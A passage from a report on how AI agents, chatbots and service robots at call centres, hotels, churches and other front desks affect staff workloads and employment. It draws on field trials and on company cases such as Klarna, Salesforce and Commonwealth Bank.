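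These customers came back no more often than others, so the AI agent apparently solved their problems about as well as a person would have. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's communication style. A general dislike of dealing with a machine could also have contributed.

A chatbot's failure can make the next conversation harder even if the worker handles it well. In Zhang and Narayandas's trial, some customers reached a worker after a chatbot had failed them. If the worker then used an AI assistant to reply very quickly, these customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their mood. A company that uses a chatbot first and then gives its workers an assistant, as Taobao does, could lose some of the speed gained from the assistant.

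### Where the freed attention went

Workers with the AI agent also did better in chats that did not involve it. These chats became about eight seconds (1.8%) shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Repeat contacts stayed the same.

The activity logs suggest that this happened because the AI agent left workers with more attention for customers whose problems it couldn't handle. While handling these customers' chats, workers with the agent switched to another chat less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. The number of chats they had open at once did not change, but the agent was doing some of the work in a few of them.

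This is direct evidence of task reallocation. The same workers did less of one task and more of another, comparison with a random control group shows that the software caused the change, and the logs record where the workers' attention went. The reallocation was very small, though. Workers spent the seconds they saved on additional, slightly harder chats, and nobody moved to different work such as training recruits or calling customers back.

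Weighted by share of chats, the 1.8% saving on the other 94% was larger than the 16.8% saving on the eligible 6%. Across all chats, length fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly.

Two features of the trial helped to produce this result. Alibaba did not change how it assigned chats, so workers whose load had become lighter did not automatically get more customers. It also paid workers for each eligible chat whether they or the AI agent handled it, but ratings affected their bonus only for chats that were not eligible, which gave workers a financial reason to spend their spare attention on those. If Alibaba had assigned more chats to each worker, the same software might have led to a smaller workforce and no improvement in service.

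The pay rule also meant Alibaba saved no wages when the AI agent finished a chat during the trial. That is reasonable for an experiment, but few companies would keep paying people for work a machine had done.

Wang and colleagues consider whether companies should assign some workers only to supervise the AI agent. These specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed and might gradually forget how to handle ordinary enquiries. If every worker both supervises the AI and handles chats, as in the trial, the company keeps the benefit for other chats, but workers may step in late. Either choice changes the role by making supervision of the AI part of the work.

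### What the trials leave open

The two Alibaba trials allow a rough comparison of the designs. The assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and slightly raised ratings. The AI agent shortened them by 3.2% overall, with higher ratings for most chats and much lower ones for a few. Neither reduced repeat contacts. The trials involved different workers and types of enquiry, and the AI agent's effect depended on how many chats Alibaba let it try, so the figures don't show which design is better in general.

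The staff savings would also be small. If shorter chats reduced labour by the full time saved, the invented call centre would need 158 people instead of 160 with Alibaba's assistant, and 155 with its AI agent. Even these savings may be overestimates, because workers with several chats open already answer one customer while waiting for another to reply.

But these figures don't measure job loss. Each trial compared individual workers inside one company on their speed, their ratings or where their attention went. A company decides the size of its workforce as a whole, so comparing workers who have the software with colleagues who don't can't show its effect on the number of jobs. The Alibaba trials lasted four weeks and 17 days, too short for a company to change its hiring plans. Alibaba then gave the software to everyone, which left no comparison group.

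All the software in these trials is old by late-2026 standards. Newer agents can almost certainly handle more kinds of enquiry and would need fewer technical escalations. If an agent could try half of all chats and finish 70% of those, it would complete 35% of contacts, compared with 2% on Taobao in 2024. Limits set by company policy should change less, because a better model still can't offer a refund that the rules forbid. It is harder to guess whether customers would now rate the agent's finished chats as highly as a person's.

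Lu says that companies are "far from being able to automate customer service completely". The trial overwhelmingly supports this claim for August 2024, but it is weaker evidence about current systems. Employers also don't need complete automation to cut jobs.

There is even less evidence on voice systems. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment in a call centre, *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, in which an older voice system reduced complaints in some cases. When the system misheard callers, however, it sent more of them to staff and left them worse off. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the largest recent voice trial, studied job interviews. It randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire.

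Applicants who spoke to the AI agent were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and they were as productive as the others. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the consistency of the AI agent's interviews, which varied less from one applicant to the next but still adapted to each person's answers, and produced more information useful for hiring.

A voice agent can evidently hold a structured conversation well enough for an employer to rely on it. But in a job interview the agent asks questions set in advance, whereas on an enquiry line it has to answer whatever the caller brings up. Job applicants also have a strong reason to be patient with the machine, unlike customers with a missing parcel.

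## Robots at welcome desks, hotels and libraries

A telephone agent is no use to a visitor standing at the desk. The organisation could put a touchscreen there, or a printed code that opens a chatbot on the visitor's phone. Either would give much the same answers as a robot using the same language model, so a robot is worth its extra cost only if its body does something useful.

### What a body adds and what it costs

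In *Liaison, safeguard, and well-being*, Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer (2022) collected 240 deployments of social robots in 41 countries between March and November 2020, when the pandemic made contact between people dangerous. Robots delivered items such as meals and medicine in 106 deployments, carried a screen for video calls in 95, did reception work such as registering arrivals and giving directions in 63, and provided information in 50. Most robots had several functions, and the few with only one either made deliveries or disinfected rooms.

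About half of these robots were in hospitals, where they could measure temperatures and hand out masks without anyone risking infection. A chatbot on a phone couldn't do these tasks, but there is now much less reason to use a machine for them. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer found their cases largely through press reports and manufacturers' publicity, so their data cover what the robots did, but not how common they were or whether they affected staffing.

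A robot on wheels can lead a traveller to the right gate. Kim, the android head in Stuttgart, and Furhat, a tabletop head with a face projected onto a mask, cannot move around, so they cannot carry a suitcase or show anyone to the lift. Both can look at a visitor, and Furhat can speak first, which may help people who would not think of opening a chatbot.

Price is a particular obstacle for small employers. About one in ten large EU companies had service robots in 2022, including robots for transport and surveillance, according to *Human–robot interaction*, a report for the EU agency Eurofound (Riso and Adascalitei, 2024). Smaller companies used them much less, mainly because of the investment and because they have less work to spread it over. A small museum has the same problem. Robots also cost money to run. Kim needs compressed air as well as electricity, and any robot in a public place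 needs somebody nearby to deal with faults and stop visitors from damaging it.

### What staff at a church wanted

Blair and colleagues interviewed 15 staff and volunteers at a British church that gets more visitors every year and has too few people to look after them. They spoke for about an hour each with five volunteers, two paid front-line workers, three heritage managers, three members of the clerical team, which includes the ministers, and two other staff. They repeatedly asked "why" to find the reasons behind each answer. The robot hadn't arrived yet and almost none of the interviewees had any experience of one, so their answers were about what they expected it to be like.

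| Task | What the interviewees thought | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chairs between events | Front-line staff and managers wanted help | Wheels and arms, but no conversation |
| Greeting visitors and repeating the rules | Front-line staff wanted relief; clergy and managers objected | A voice at the entrance |
| Helping visitors who speak other languages | Almost everyone wanted this | Translation, with or without a body |
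| Giving tours | All groups thought a robot unsuitable | Knowledge, movement and a personal style |
| Talking about faith or grief | The clergy firmly refused; others wanted the robot to avoid religion | More than information |

The staff wanted help with moving chairs, translating and greeting. A talking head on a table can't move chairs, and a phone can translate, so greeting is the only one of these tasks for which a social robot is the obvious choice, but the staff disagreed about it.

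Front-line workers said the welcome desk was tiring because they repeat the same things all day, such as telling visitors not to bring drinks in. A volunteer thought it a waste to keep an experienced colleague there, though one volunteer who disliked desk duty said that some colleagues love it. A member of the clerical team wanted a person from the church to welcome people, and another feared that the press would mock the church for putting a machine where a person should be. Managers worried that visitors would pay attention to the robot instead of the chapel.

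That remark complicates any plan to automate "the boring parts" of a job. Greeting visitors is drudgery for one person and the best part of the day for another with the same role and tasks. An employer can't tell from a job description which tasks a particular employee finds boring.

The staff also wanted tight limits on what the robot would discuss. Managers preferred it to discuss heritage and avoid the subjective parts of religion. However, people at the desk currently answer many other questions, such as how to get to other attractions. A robot limited to heritage would leave that part of the work undone, so someone would still have to be available.

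The rejection of robot tours surprised Blair and colleagues, because guiding is one of the most common uses of robots in museums. However, most museums that use robot guides are science museums, where the robot is itself an exhibit. At the church, volunteers build tours around their own interests, and several interviewees considered this variety a strength. Another volunteer thought a robot would make the information more consistent. Some staff also thought a robot could be useful for visitors who are nervous around people or embarrassed to ask a question they think is stupid.

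These findings come from interviews with 15 people at one church, and those most hostile to robots may not have volunteered. The disagreements are therefore more informative than the number of people on each side.

### Why volunteers are a special case

A robot that takes over an hour of a volunteer's work saves the church no wages. The church gains only if the volunteer does something else useful in that hour, and the volunteer can go home instead. The volunteers interviewed gave their time because they were interested in the church's history and felt they had something to offer. Blair and colleagues warn that if the robot talks to visitors beside the historic objects and the volunteers do more of the greeting, some volunteers may leave, which would worsen the staff shortage.

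If a robot takes over 20 hours of conversation a week at a church, and five volunteers who each gave six hours a week then lose interest and stop coming, the church ends up with 10 fewer hours of help a week. A paid clerk might stay in a duller job for the wage, at least until something better came along, but volunteers have no wage to keep them there.

Employment figures leave out volunteers, so they would not show such a loss. But volunteers might stay longer if a robot took only the work that nobody likes.

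The warning is still a prediction, since no volunteer had left because of a robot. But it fits what the interviewees said about their motives and earlier research on why people volunteer. The managers already knew of the risk, and let the researchers in partly to understand their staff's concerns.

### Three days with the robot in the church

Blair and colleagues then tried out a robot without giving it the most disputed tasks. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes how a Furhat robot spent three days surveying visitors about their visit and answering questions about the church's history. It spoke English, French, German, Italian, Spanish and Mandarin. One of the researchers walked around the building and took notes on what people did.

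Many visitors didn't notice the robot. Others stared at it when it spoke, said nothing and walked away. Some held up a phone to film it, which hid their faces from the camera it relied on. People mistook the microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up, and children and adults touched the robot's face. The researcher intervened once, when a visitor tried to roll the robot's head, because pressure on the head can damage the motors.

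Crowds gathered to watch single conversations and risked blocking the way through the building. Some people stopped to read the large sign explaining the research and then left, while others saw them standing there, thought the robot was busy and didn't wait. A couple leaned on the microphone's stand to photograph the church. One group kept asking questions unrelated to the building, and when the robot ended the conversation, as its designers had intended, a member of the group called it "a whore".

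One visitor happily talked to ChatGPT on a phone but didn't want other people to see them using AI in public. Another worried about disturbing the quiet. The robot's body was a disadvantage for these two, since the same software on a phone would have let them ask in private.

Blair and colleagues suggest fixing the microphone in place, labelling the parts, adding a more entertaining sign and providing a tablet that shows what the robot has heard and lets visitors choose a language. These are sensible changes, but a tablet with those functions is close to an information kiosk, and the researchers caution against making it the main way to use the robot.

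The paper deliberately concentrates on unusual encounters, so it doesn't count how many visitors got a good answer. Nobody measured whether the staff had fewer questions to deal with, and a researcher was always on the church floor. The pilot is good evidence that an unattended robot can make work for somebody, but it can't show whether the robot would save more work than it makes.

### Visitors in Stuttgart

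Kim's trial provides only a little numerical data. Heisler and colleagues gave a questionnaire to people who had talked to the robot. One item was a rating from 0 to 10 of how useful it would be to have the robot there.

| Location | Days | Questionnaires | Average usefulness | Median | Rough 95% range for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist office | 5 | 19 | 7.0 | 8 | 5.5–8.5 |
| Building authority | 4 | 7 (6 for this question) | 5.5 | 6 | 1.7–9.3 |
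| City library | 5 | 23 | 7.7 | 8 | 6.8–8.6 |

The last column follows from the published averages and standard deviations:

range = average ± *t* × standard deviation ÷ √*n*

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *t* is a multiplier that gets larger as *n* gets smaller. With six answers, the building authority's true average could be almost anything. Heisler and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three locations, but the trial was too small to detect anything except a very large difference, so the locations may not have been equally suitable.

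The ranges also assume a random sample, but the respondents weren't one. Nine of the 49 had come specially to see the robot, and people who walked past it didn't fill in a form. Kim was on the front desk at the tourist office for 40 hours, and people there filled in about one questionnaire every two hours, though more people than that probably spoke to it. Most respondents at the building authority probably worked in the building, so Kim's low rating there is a poor guide to what building permit applicants would think.

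Most respondents found Kim easy to use, with averages between 5.7 and 6.4 out of 7. They rated the robot's usefulness lower, between 3.5 and 4.6, but those questions asked mainly whether it improved their performance, productivity and effectiveness. Such questions don't suit people on holiday, so the low scores may be due more to the questionnaire than to Kim.

People spoke 17 languages and dialects to the robot, but 40 of the 49 respondents used German, 10 used English and eight used French, while most of the other languages had a single speaker. Some visitors tried several languages, which suggests that they were testing the robot and not only looking for help. The count of 17 is therefore not strong evidence that the robot filled a language gap, though the gap is real for a tourist who speaks only Korean, even if such a visitor comes in once a week.

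In an earlier museum trial, before the researchers extended the software, visitors had rated another android, Andrea, about as useful. Heisler and colleagues say this raises questions about how much the extensions achieved. Apart from the ten complaints about delay, five respondents found the head uncanny, and seven called it funny, nice or innovative. The typical conversation lasted five minutes, far longer than it takes to ask when a tour leaves, apparently because people were enjoying themselves or waiting for replies.

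Nobody recorded whether the staff beside Kim answered fewer questions that week, or whether visitors who had talked to Kim then asked a person the same question. A trial could have shown this without questionnaires by alternating days with and without the robot and counting the enquiries to staff on each.

### When managers and staff said no

Robots also need the approval of the people who run the desk. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to put a multilingual Furhat robot in a British university's student services centre to answer common questions from newly arrived international students. The researchers sat beside the support officers to learn what students ask, and agreed with a manager to start in January 2024. Shortly before that date, the management changed and the new managers cancelled the trial.

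Reviving the study took several months. The researchers showed the managers and staff videos of the robot and every dialogue it could have, and explained that they needed only a table from the centre. The managers then agreed, and the study ran just before the 2024/25 academic year. The cancellation was a delay caused largely by staff turnover, and Ashkenazi and colleagues don't attribute it to fears about jobs.

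At a Scottish charity's advice service for refugees and asylum seekers, the staff at first refused to have a robot. They hadn't seen it working and couldn't imagine how it would fit in with the volunteers and visitors. After a demonstration, they accepted it in the lounge, where people could choose to talk to it, but not in the room where they gave advice. They suggested that it could enrol people in English courses, which would have given it administrative work, but this failed because the staff were reluctant to open their database and the colleges didn't cooperate.

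The robot ended up explaining, in the visitors' own languages, how to download an app and unlock a free rental bicycle, because the charity's clients had been struggling with the English instructions. It clearly filled a gap, and it did so because the staff chose the task. But the task was far from the office's main work, which can happen even after everybody has agreed to a robot.

### Staff numbers where robots already work

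None of these trials could show an effect on employment, because the researchers supplied the robots and left them in place for only days. Evidence on staffing has to come from employers that bought their own robots, and few of those robots are used at desks.

Rukumnuaykit, Pholphirul and Phaphimolwat (2025) surveyed businesses in five sectors across ten of Thailand's main tourist provinces for *Post-COVID-19 adoption of service robots in Thai tourism enterprises*. Businesses with high revenue were more inclined to adopt advanced technology. In the analysis, unskilled workers were the easiest to replace, and workers in larger firms were more vulnerable than those in smaller ones, especially in hotels and other accommodation. The paper assesses who is at risk but doesn't establish how many people lost their jobs.

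Blair and colleagues cite the Thai survey when they write that robots' effects on jobs now extend to information work. The survey is weak support for that claim because unskilled hotel work includes a lot of cleaning and carrying, and a robot that takes over the luggage has no bearing on the job of the person who answers questions.

Japanese nursing homes have much better data on staff numbers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 survey of 857 homes, 26% of which had some kind of robot. Homes with robots had 3 to 8% more staff than those without, after adjusting for differences in size, residents and location. But homes that can't find workers may be the most eager to buy robots, which would make robots look worse for employment than they are.

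To get around this, the researchers used differences in government subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to about $1,000 in 2017. Some planned to subsidise many robots and others none. Roughly, the researchers compared high- and low-subsidy areas and divided the difference in staffing by the difference in the share of homes with robots.

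Ni and colleagues used the same method for Alibaba's assistant, but Alibaba assigned access at random, whereas prefectures chose their own subsidies. The method also magnifies errors because it divides the difference in staffing by the difference in robot adoption. Suppose homes in generous prefectures had 5% more staff and were 20 percentage points more likely to have robots. The estimated effect would be 5% divided by 0.2, or 25%. If two of those five points were due to a better local supply of part-time workers, the estimate would be ten points too high. Eggleston and colleagues checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, which makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

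The researchers estimate that robots raised a care home's total staff by about 26%. All of the increase was among workers on temporary, flexible or part-time contracts. The number of care workers on such contracts roughly doubled, from an average of about 12. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to call staff retention a problem. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre behind the study, presents this as evidence that robots can complement care workers.

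The size of the effect is hard to believe. An average home has 80 staff, so 26% is about 21 extra people. Yet the study found no significant effect on revenue growth, the state sets the prices, and most homes were nearly full. It is difficult to see how a home could pay for that many more workers unless they worked short hours. The survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time post with two part-time ones would appear to have grown. The estimates for permanent staff were negative, though not clearly different from zero, so some of the growth may be a change in contracts.

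In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, three of the same researchers (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) got a more modest result from their own, more recent surveys from 2020 and 2022, which also recorded how much of each task robots did. According to their brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, homes with 10% more robots had 0.24% more staff. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 1.2 more care workers or nurses. Robot use was also associated with lower staff turnover, less use of physical restraints and fewer cases of bed sores, but robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

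Lee and colleagues also report that as robots took over some tasks, care workers shifted their effort towards those that need a "human touch". Employment held up as tasks moved, in a sector with too few workers and much unmet need.

We can't expect the same result at reception desks. Only 2.8% of the homes in the 2017 survey, about 24 of them, had robots for communication. Most of the others had devices that monitor beds, lift people or help them walk. A robot that answers questions about opening hours is much more likely to leave a worker with nothing to do than a sensor that detects falls, because the robot finishes the task itself, while the sensor sends a care worker to the room.

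### Seven European workplaces

Riso and Adascalitei's report includes a case closer to front-desk work, a restaurant in Sweden with 45 to 50 staff that used social robots. Researchers visited it and six other workplaces between December 2022 and April 2023: two warehouses, a factory, a cleaning company, a hospital and a hospital laboratory. They interviewed 61 people, about half of them ordinary workers in group discussions.

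None of the seven had made anyone redundant because of the robots. The restaurant's waiting staff said the robot eased the physical strain of the job, and some noticed this most on the day after a busy shift. Management was planning to use robots in other restaurants because trained staff were hard to find and keep. Riso and Adascalitei note that this could affect employment later.

The report lists reasons its findings may be too positive. Many companies refused to take part, and those that agreed were eager to share good experiences. Managers or their press offices may have chosen which workers the researchers met, and the robots were fairly new. "No redundancies" also leaves out posts that an employer stops filling. In a restaurant that can't recruit, an unfilled post may be the reason for the robot or the result of it, and interviews alone can't show which.

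Nobody's pay rose in any of the workplaces. At the hospital, a system that prepared medicines faster didn't give nurses more time with each patient, and seems to have added to their workload.

Robots can also change who does what in a restaurant. Tuomi, Tussyadiah and Stienmetz (2020), in *Service Robots and the Changing Roles of Employees in Restaurants*, observed 22 restaurants with robots in the United States and Japan. Some made customers register with a robot butler at the door, and staff stepped in when people got stuck. In six restaurants, employees watched the service on cameras from a control room and came out only to solve problems. Where robots supported the waiting staff instead of replacing them, staff could spend more time talking to guests. But at an American coffee shop where a robot made the drinks, the only employee looked bored whenever there were no customers to talk to.

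### The Henn-na Hotel

The best-known attempt to staff a hotel with robots ended with the hotel bringing people back. The Henn-na ("Strange") Hotel opened in Sasebo, Japan, in 2015 with 80 robots and later added more to entertain guests, including human- and dog-shaped dancers in the lobby, according to The Real Deal (2019). By January 2019 it had removed more than half of its 243 robots. In a radio interview carried by WFAE (2019), a journalist who had covered the hotel said that its seven human staff spent most of their time recharging robots and helping guests when the machines failed, and had to work overtime to keep up.

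Only one of the two kinds of failure has since become easy to fix. The front-desk robots couldn't answer questions about local attractions or how to get to the airport, according to a digest of press reports by Best Practice AI, a consultancy. Any current language model with the right documents can do that. Better conversation doesn't help with the other failures. The check-in robots needed a person to copy foreign guests' passports, and the luggage robots reached only some of the rooms, got stuck trying to pass each other and broke down when wet, Gizmodo reported.

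The hotel kept many of its robots, although its retreat from them is often described as a victory for human workers. It may have kept as many as 121, more than it had on opening day. Seven people is also a small staff for a hotel, even with overtime. None of these accounts gives the staffing of a similar hotel without robots, so they can't show how many jobs the robots replaced, before or after the cuts. They do show that the robots created new work, which the hotel first gave to its existing staff.

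### Replacements, extra help or attractions

Hotels are trying again with better software. A humanoid hotel assistant was being tested in Bratislava in July 2026, according to Noviny.sk's *Robot, ktorý vás privíta* (2026) ("The robot that welcomes you"). In November the company YYForce announced a humanoid concierge called Six Seven for a Novotel in Singapore. It gave neither a starting date nor the number of robots, according to AiSeek's *YYForce announces Six Seven, a humanoid concierge planned for a Singapore hotel* (2026). These are still tests and announcements, so there are no staffing results yet.

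There is stronger evidence that robots attract visitors than that they replace staff. People made special trips to see Kim, crowds formed in the church, and the Henn-na Hotel bought robots purely to entertain. An attraction can be good for business and may even add work for staff. But its value depends on novelty, so a hotel that has a robot because guests photograph it will want something else once every hotel has one.

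The evidence for gap-filling is strongest in places that were already short of staff or languages, such as the nursing homes and the refugee service. But a restaurant that buys robots because it can't find waiters may, within a few years, no longer need to look for them, which would leave job seekers with one fewer place to apply.

No study described here documents a robot at an information desk taking a particular person's job, partly because desks often need someone present for keys, passports and security, and partly because hardly anyone has counted job losses. Desk jobs could also disappear without robots. A hotel can reduce its reception staff if guests check in on their phones and ask its AI agent about breakfast.

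The most ambitious plan is for a 44-room hotel in Shenzhen, China, which is due to open with robots as its staff, according to Enikos' *Κίνα* (2026) ("China"). Abdullahi (2026), in *World’s First Robot-Run Hotel Set to Open in China by 2027*, lists check-in, luggage, cleaning, room service and security among the jobs for machines from the Chinese company Pudu Robotics. Because the hotel is new and has no earlier workforce to cut, it could employ far fewer people than other hotels of its size without dismissing anybody. A better measure of its effect on jobs would be the number of people it employs per room after a year or two, including the technicians who step in when the robots fail.

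## Why employers cut, redeploy or rehire staff

In the invented call centre, the AI agent frees the working time of about 37 people, but a manager has to decide what happens to their posts. The company can dismiss people, wait for enough of them to leave, send less work to an outside contractor, move staff to other departments, or keep everyone and shorten customers' waits. Companies often combine these options and tend to emphasise the most flattering one in public.

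| Decision | Attraction for the employer | Where a lost job would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Lay staff off | Saves wages quickly | Redundancy notices, company headcount |
| Leave vacancies open | No severance pay, little conflict | Company headcount, fewer job advertisements |
| Cut back a contractor | No dismissals of its own | The contractor's headcount, often abroad |
| Move staff to other work | Keeps people who know the product | The support team's headcount only |
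| Keep the same staff | Faster or better service | Nowhere, since no job has gone |

### Waiting for people to leave

Call-centre workers change jobs so often that an employer rarely needs to dismiss them. Max Ball, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, put average turnover at 30% a year in October 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Conversational AI to take on even more roles as technology develops*. He expected companies to dismiss few people when they automate and simply not to hire replacements. If a company hires nobody, the time it needs to shrink is

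years = ln(staff needed ÷ present staff) ÷ ln(1 − yearly turnover)

At 30% turnover, the hypothetical call centre would shrink from 160 people to 123 in about nine months. It would take less than five months at the 60% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite for contact centres, and a little over two years at the receptionists' 11%. The gap between 30% and 60% shows how imprecise the industry's figures are, but at either rate, only employers unwilling to wait several months would need layoffs.

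The formula is somewhat too optimistic because new recruits usually leave at the highest rate, and a centre that has stopped hiring soon has few of them. The manager also can't choose who goes, so the centre might lose both of its Portuguese speakers and keep everyone who is good at resetting passwords. But if the AI agent performs poorly, the company can easily correct the mistake by advertising jobs again, and hardly anyone outside will notice.

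### Klarna

People often say, mostly incorrectly, that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced staff with AI, saw the AI fail, and gave the staff their jobs back.

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI agent had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to CX Dive. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Klarna equated this with the work of 700 agents in a press release it later deleted. That works out to about 3,300 chats per agent per month, or one every three minutes of the working day, which is possible for someone handling several short chats at once. The 700 was an estimate of workload, but later accounts turned it into a number of people dismissed. Salesforce, which itself sells AI agents, has written that Klarna made headlines for "replacing 700 customer service employees with AI".

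In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality", Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna then began a pilot with human agents, including students, professionals and entrepreneurs. CX Dive reported that one aim was to replace the thousands of service workers Klarna employed through contractors. The AI still handled two-thirds of enquiries. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents. Siemiatkowski disputed the headlines about a retreat from AI, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*.

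By February 2026 Klarna was asking its keenest customers to answer enquiries part-time from home, which Siemiatkowski compared to driving for Uber. He also said that nobody at Klarna had lost a job, because the company had sent less work to contractors and left vacancies unfilled. That may be literally true, but it is very weak evidence about service jobs, because Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes outsourced service workers as people "who are not part of Klarna's workforce". The pilot returned some of the work to people, but on looser terms, and nothing suggests that they were the same people who had done it before.

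Klarna does publish some figures that are better evidence than interviews:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, without consultants | 3,422 (end of 2024) | 2,795 (end of 2025) | −18% |
| Cost of customer service and operations, fourth quarter | $46m (2024) | $51m (2025) | +10% |
| Cost of customer service and operations, second quarter | $51m (2025) | $58m (2026) | +14% |

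Klarna's annual report records 740 departures in 2025, or 22% of the staff at the start of the year. The year-end totals imply that the company hired between 110 and 170 people, or one for every four to seven who left. The 740 includes everyone who left, so it can't be used to confirm that there were no dismissals. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing for investors, reports that headcount has fallen 49% since 2022. The company credits AI, but the figure covers only its own employees, many of them engineers, and not the contractors' staff who used to answer the chats.

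In the fourth quarter of 2025, Klarna's revenue grew by 38% and its service and operations costs by 10%, or 2% after adjusting for exchange rates. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 27%, these costs by 14% and the number of active customers by 8% (Klarna, 2026). Klarna was therefore spending slightly more on service and operations per customer than a year earlier. Some of the increase may reflect exchange rates, software or operations unrelated to service, so the number of human agents could still be falling. Klarna's claimed saving has also kept growing, and Computer Weekly reports that the AI now does the work of 853 full-time staff.

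Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's own workforce to fall below 2,000 by 2030, again mostly by not replacing leavers.

### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American business software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had reduced customer support "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads" (quoted in Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). AI agents had handled 1.5 million enquiries and people about the same number, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. The company then told journalists that it had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and other work.

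Salesforce says its support team shrank through attrition and redeployment. Even if the "hundreds" of people it moved numbered 900, more than 3,000 of the 4,000 lost posts must have gone some other way. If 30% of a team of 9,000 left in a year and nobody replaced them, the team would lose 2,700 people, which together with the moves would almost account for the fall. At 11%, it would lose only about 1,000. Salesforce's support engineers may well leave less often than the average call-centre worker, and one of the employees it profiled had spent more than eight years in technical support.

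Salesforce's 44% cut in staff is also surprisingly large. If the AI agent took half the contacts, and mostly the easy ones, it should have saved well under half the labour, as in the invented call centre. The larger cut suggests that the automated contacts took almost as long as the others, that the remaining staff became busier, or that Salesforce was also cutting for other reasons.

In a later article on its redeployments, Salesforce reports that its AI resolved 63% of 2.6 million conversations, which leaves more than a third unresolved. Salesforce says there that it reached this total within a few months of the launch in early 2025, but in its other article it gives the same total for a whole year. Salesforce sells this software, so both articles also serve as advertising.

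Salesforce did redeploy some support staff. One support engineer moved to contract renewals, where she can deal with the technical complaints that make customers want to leave. Others joined the team that checks the AI agent's answers, a good example of reinstatement. But Salesforce chose which employees to profile, so anyone who disliked their new job and resigned wouldn't appear in the article.

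Salesforce has continued to cut jobs since then. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports 59 layoffs in Washington state and 74 in San Francisco, effective from 5 October. These numbers come from notices to state officials, so they are much more reliable than a remark on a podcast. The notices don't mention AI, and the Washington jobs were largely in engineering, including some technical support. The 133 cuts are about 0.2% of a workforce of roughly 80,000. IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Lays Off Manager Whose Last Day Falls on Her 12th Work* (2026) reports another round in November, with no total disclosed. Salesforce may have displaced thousands of support jobs, but the evidence for that number is a statement by its chief executive.

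### The Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank announced job cuts before checking its decision. In July 2025, it said that 45 customer service jobs would go after it introduced an AI voice bot, according to Information Age. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) explains that the bot sorts incoming calls. This may save the time staff spend transferring callers, but staff still handle most of the conversation.

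The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union called this an "outright lie" and said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

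In August the bank apologised and withdrew the redundancies. Its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", a spokesperson said in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The bank didn't specify its mistake, so the statement doesn't confirm the union's account of rising calls, although overtime would be hard to explain if calls had fallen. The 45 workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave voluntarily, so some may have left even though their roles were saved.

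Commonwealth Bank (CBA) kept automating after it reversed 45 job cuts. Its retail bank used an AI agent to direct customers to the right support, and in July 2026 CBA was extending the agent to other parts of the business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. According to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, CBA had also scaled back an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI, which removed hundreds of jobs with no formal layoffs at the bank itself. That is several times the number of jobs in the reversal. The 45 employees had a union that could challenge the bank's reasoning, whereas contractors' staff often fall outside the client's redundancy process.

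In November 2026, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced a two-day parliamentary hearing over thousands of job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). That total includes cuts due to both AI and offshoring, and only those due to AI would count as job displacement in this report.

### Microsoft, Uber and the contractors

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, Uber and other large companies were relying more on AI for customer service and that call-centre jobs were falling quickly as a result. Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026) ("AI is taking call-centre workers' place") repeats Bloomberg's warning that the worst effects could come in India and the Philippines. Greater use of AI at Microsoft or Uber is evidence of a change in what they buy. When call-centre workers are employed by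 suppliers, the companies' own headcounts don't include them, so counting lost jobs would require following each contract to the supplier and finding out whether the workers moved to another client.

Suppliers have their own reasons to sound calm about job losses. Teleperformance, the largest call-centre operator, has 500,000 employees. One of its executives, Alan Winters, told Gale (2025), in *How the world's largest call center operator is blending artificial intelligence*, that AI "is not going to replace all of our jobs". His statement would still be true if the company cut most of those jobs.

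### What the consultancies predicted

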